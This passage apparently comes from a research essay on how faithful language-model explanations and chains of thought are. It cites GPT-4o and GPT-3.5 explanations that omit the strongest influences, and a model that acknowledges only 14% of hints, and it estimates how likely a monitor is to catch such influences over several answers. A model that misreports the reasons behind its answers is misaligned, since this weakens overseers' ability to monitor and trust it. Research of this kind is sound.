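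Every explanation leaves things out, and brevity is a reasonable defence of a short one that names the main influences. A lender who mentions A's income and job hasn't denied that the guarantor would also have been enough. But brevity doesn't excuse explanations that regularly include concepts with almost no effect and omit the one with the largest effect, as GPT-4o's did in the bake sale question.

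Brief explanations can be judged fairly by the predictions that follow from them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and would score a description in proportion to the number of correct counterfactual predictions it supports, so a harmless omission would not lower the score. But someone who read GPT-3.5's explanations in the nursing example would wrongly expect the 26-year-old to stay ahead after the genders were swapped.

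Incomplete reasoning can also be useful to someone who monitors a model over many answers. Young attributes this argument to Bowen Baker and colleagues, who hold that chains of thought can be highly informative without being fully faithful. If a model acknowledges an influence 70% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, there is a 97% chance that it will acknowledge the influence at least once in three influenced answers. StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged only 14% of the hints about its own previous answer, which would lower the chance to about 36%.
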